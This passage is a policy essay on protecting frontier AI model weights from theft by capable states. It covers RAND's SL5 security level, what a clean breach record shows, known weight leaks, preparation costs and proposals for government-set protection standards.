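Here b is the chance, before looking at the record, that somebody has broken in, and d is the chance that the company would have noticed a break-in. If b is 20% and the company would notice only one break-in in ten, a clean record lowers the chance of a break-in from 20% to 18%. If it would notice nine in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. A clean record is therefore useful evidence that nobody has broken in only if the company has shown, for example with unannounced tests, that it notices intruders.

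The most capable attackers are the hardest to notice, so a clean record is weakest as evidence of security against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by such groups go undiscovered for years. A data centre that is new, or has only recently begun to hold valuable weights, has hardly any record to judge.

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks began with a copy that the company had given to outsiders, so a penetration test of the company's own network would have missed the weakness.

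### The dispute over SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could reach SL5 at the time. It didn't believe that standard products could protect any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group behind the draft, says that on the present path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect the models that automate research to need SL5 most.

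Some people with experience of government security argue that a state which makes a theft one of its few top priorities will succeed whatever the defender does, and that no company would accept the necessary isolation. They may be right about the extreme case. But even the best spies have limited time and people, so a defence that turns a three-month operation into a three-year one will prevent some thefts and make others pointless. SL5 is therefore worth pursuing even if no site ever fully meets it.

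Preparing for SL5 mostly costs money, for example to build a shielded hall where researchers can still work normally. Suppose preparation costs $500 million, there is a 20% chance that a company will need SL5, and being unprepared would then cost it $5 billion. Preparation avoids an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is worth the price. Working under SL5 also takes up research time, but a company can put that off until it has a model that needs the protection.

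The decision can't wait long, because switching takes up to six months and the model is vulnerable in the meantime. Six months is also a long time in this industry. According to Mathur, Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore uses up an eighth to a quarter of that American lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the postponed launches "costly delays". Few companies will accept such delays for long if their competitors don't, which is a good argument for imposing the same rule on all.

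Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The case for this is strongest where a theft would hurt people outside the company, because a company that bears only part of the loss tends to spend too little on preventing it, as with the British banks and their cash machines. Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly than companies can, and they know more about foreign spies.

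Government control wouldn't guarantee security. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, but warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services carry out operations at home. A company there may not want the state inside its data centre.

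The most sensible arrangement is probably for the government to decide how much protection each kind of model needs and have outsiders test that protection, while the company runs the controls. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, proposes something similar. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as the US government already does for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

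The proposal gives the agencies six months to publish the levels. That seems too short for defences against the most capable states, on which RAND's experts couldn't agree even in principle. It may be long enough for the equivalents of SL1 to SL3, where the experts disagreed mostly about details.
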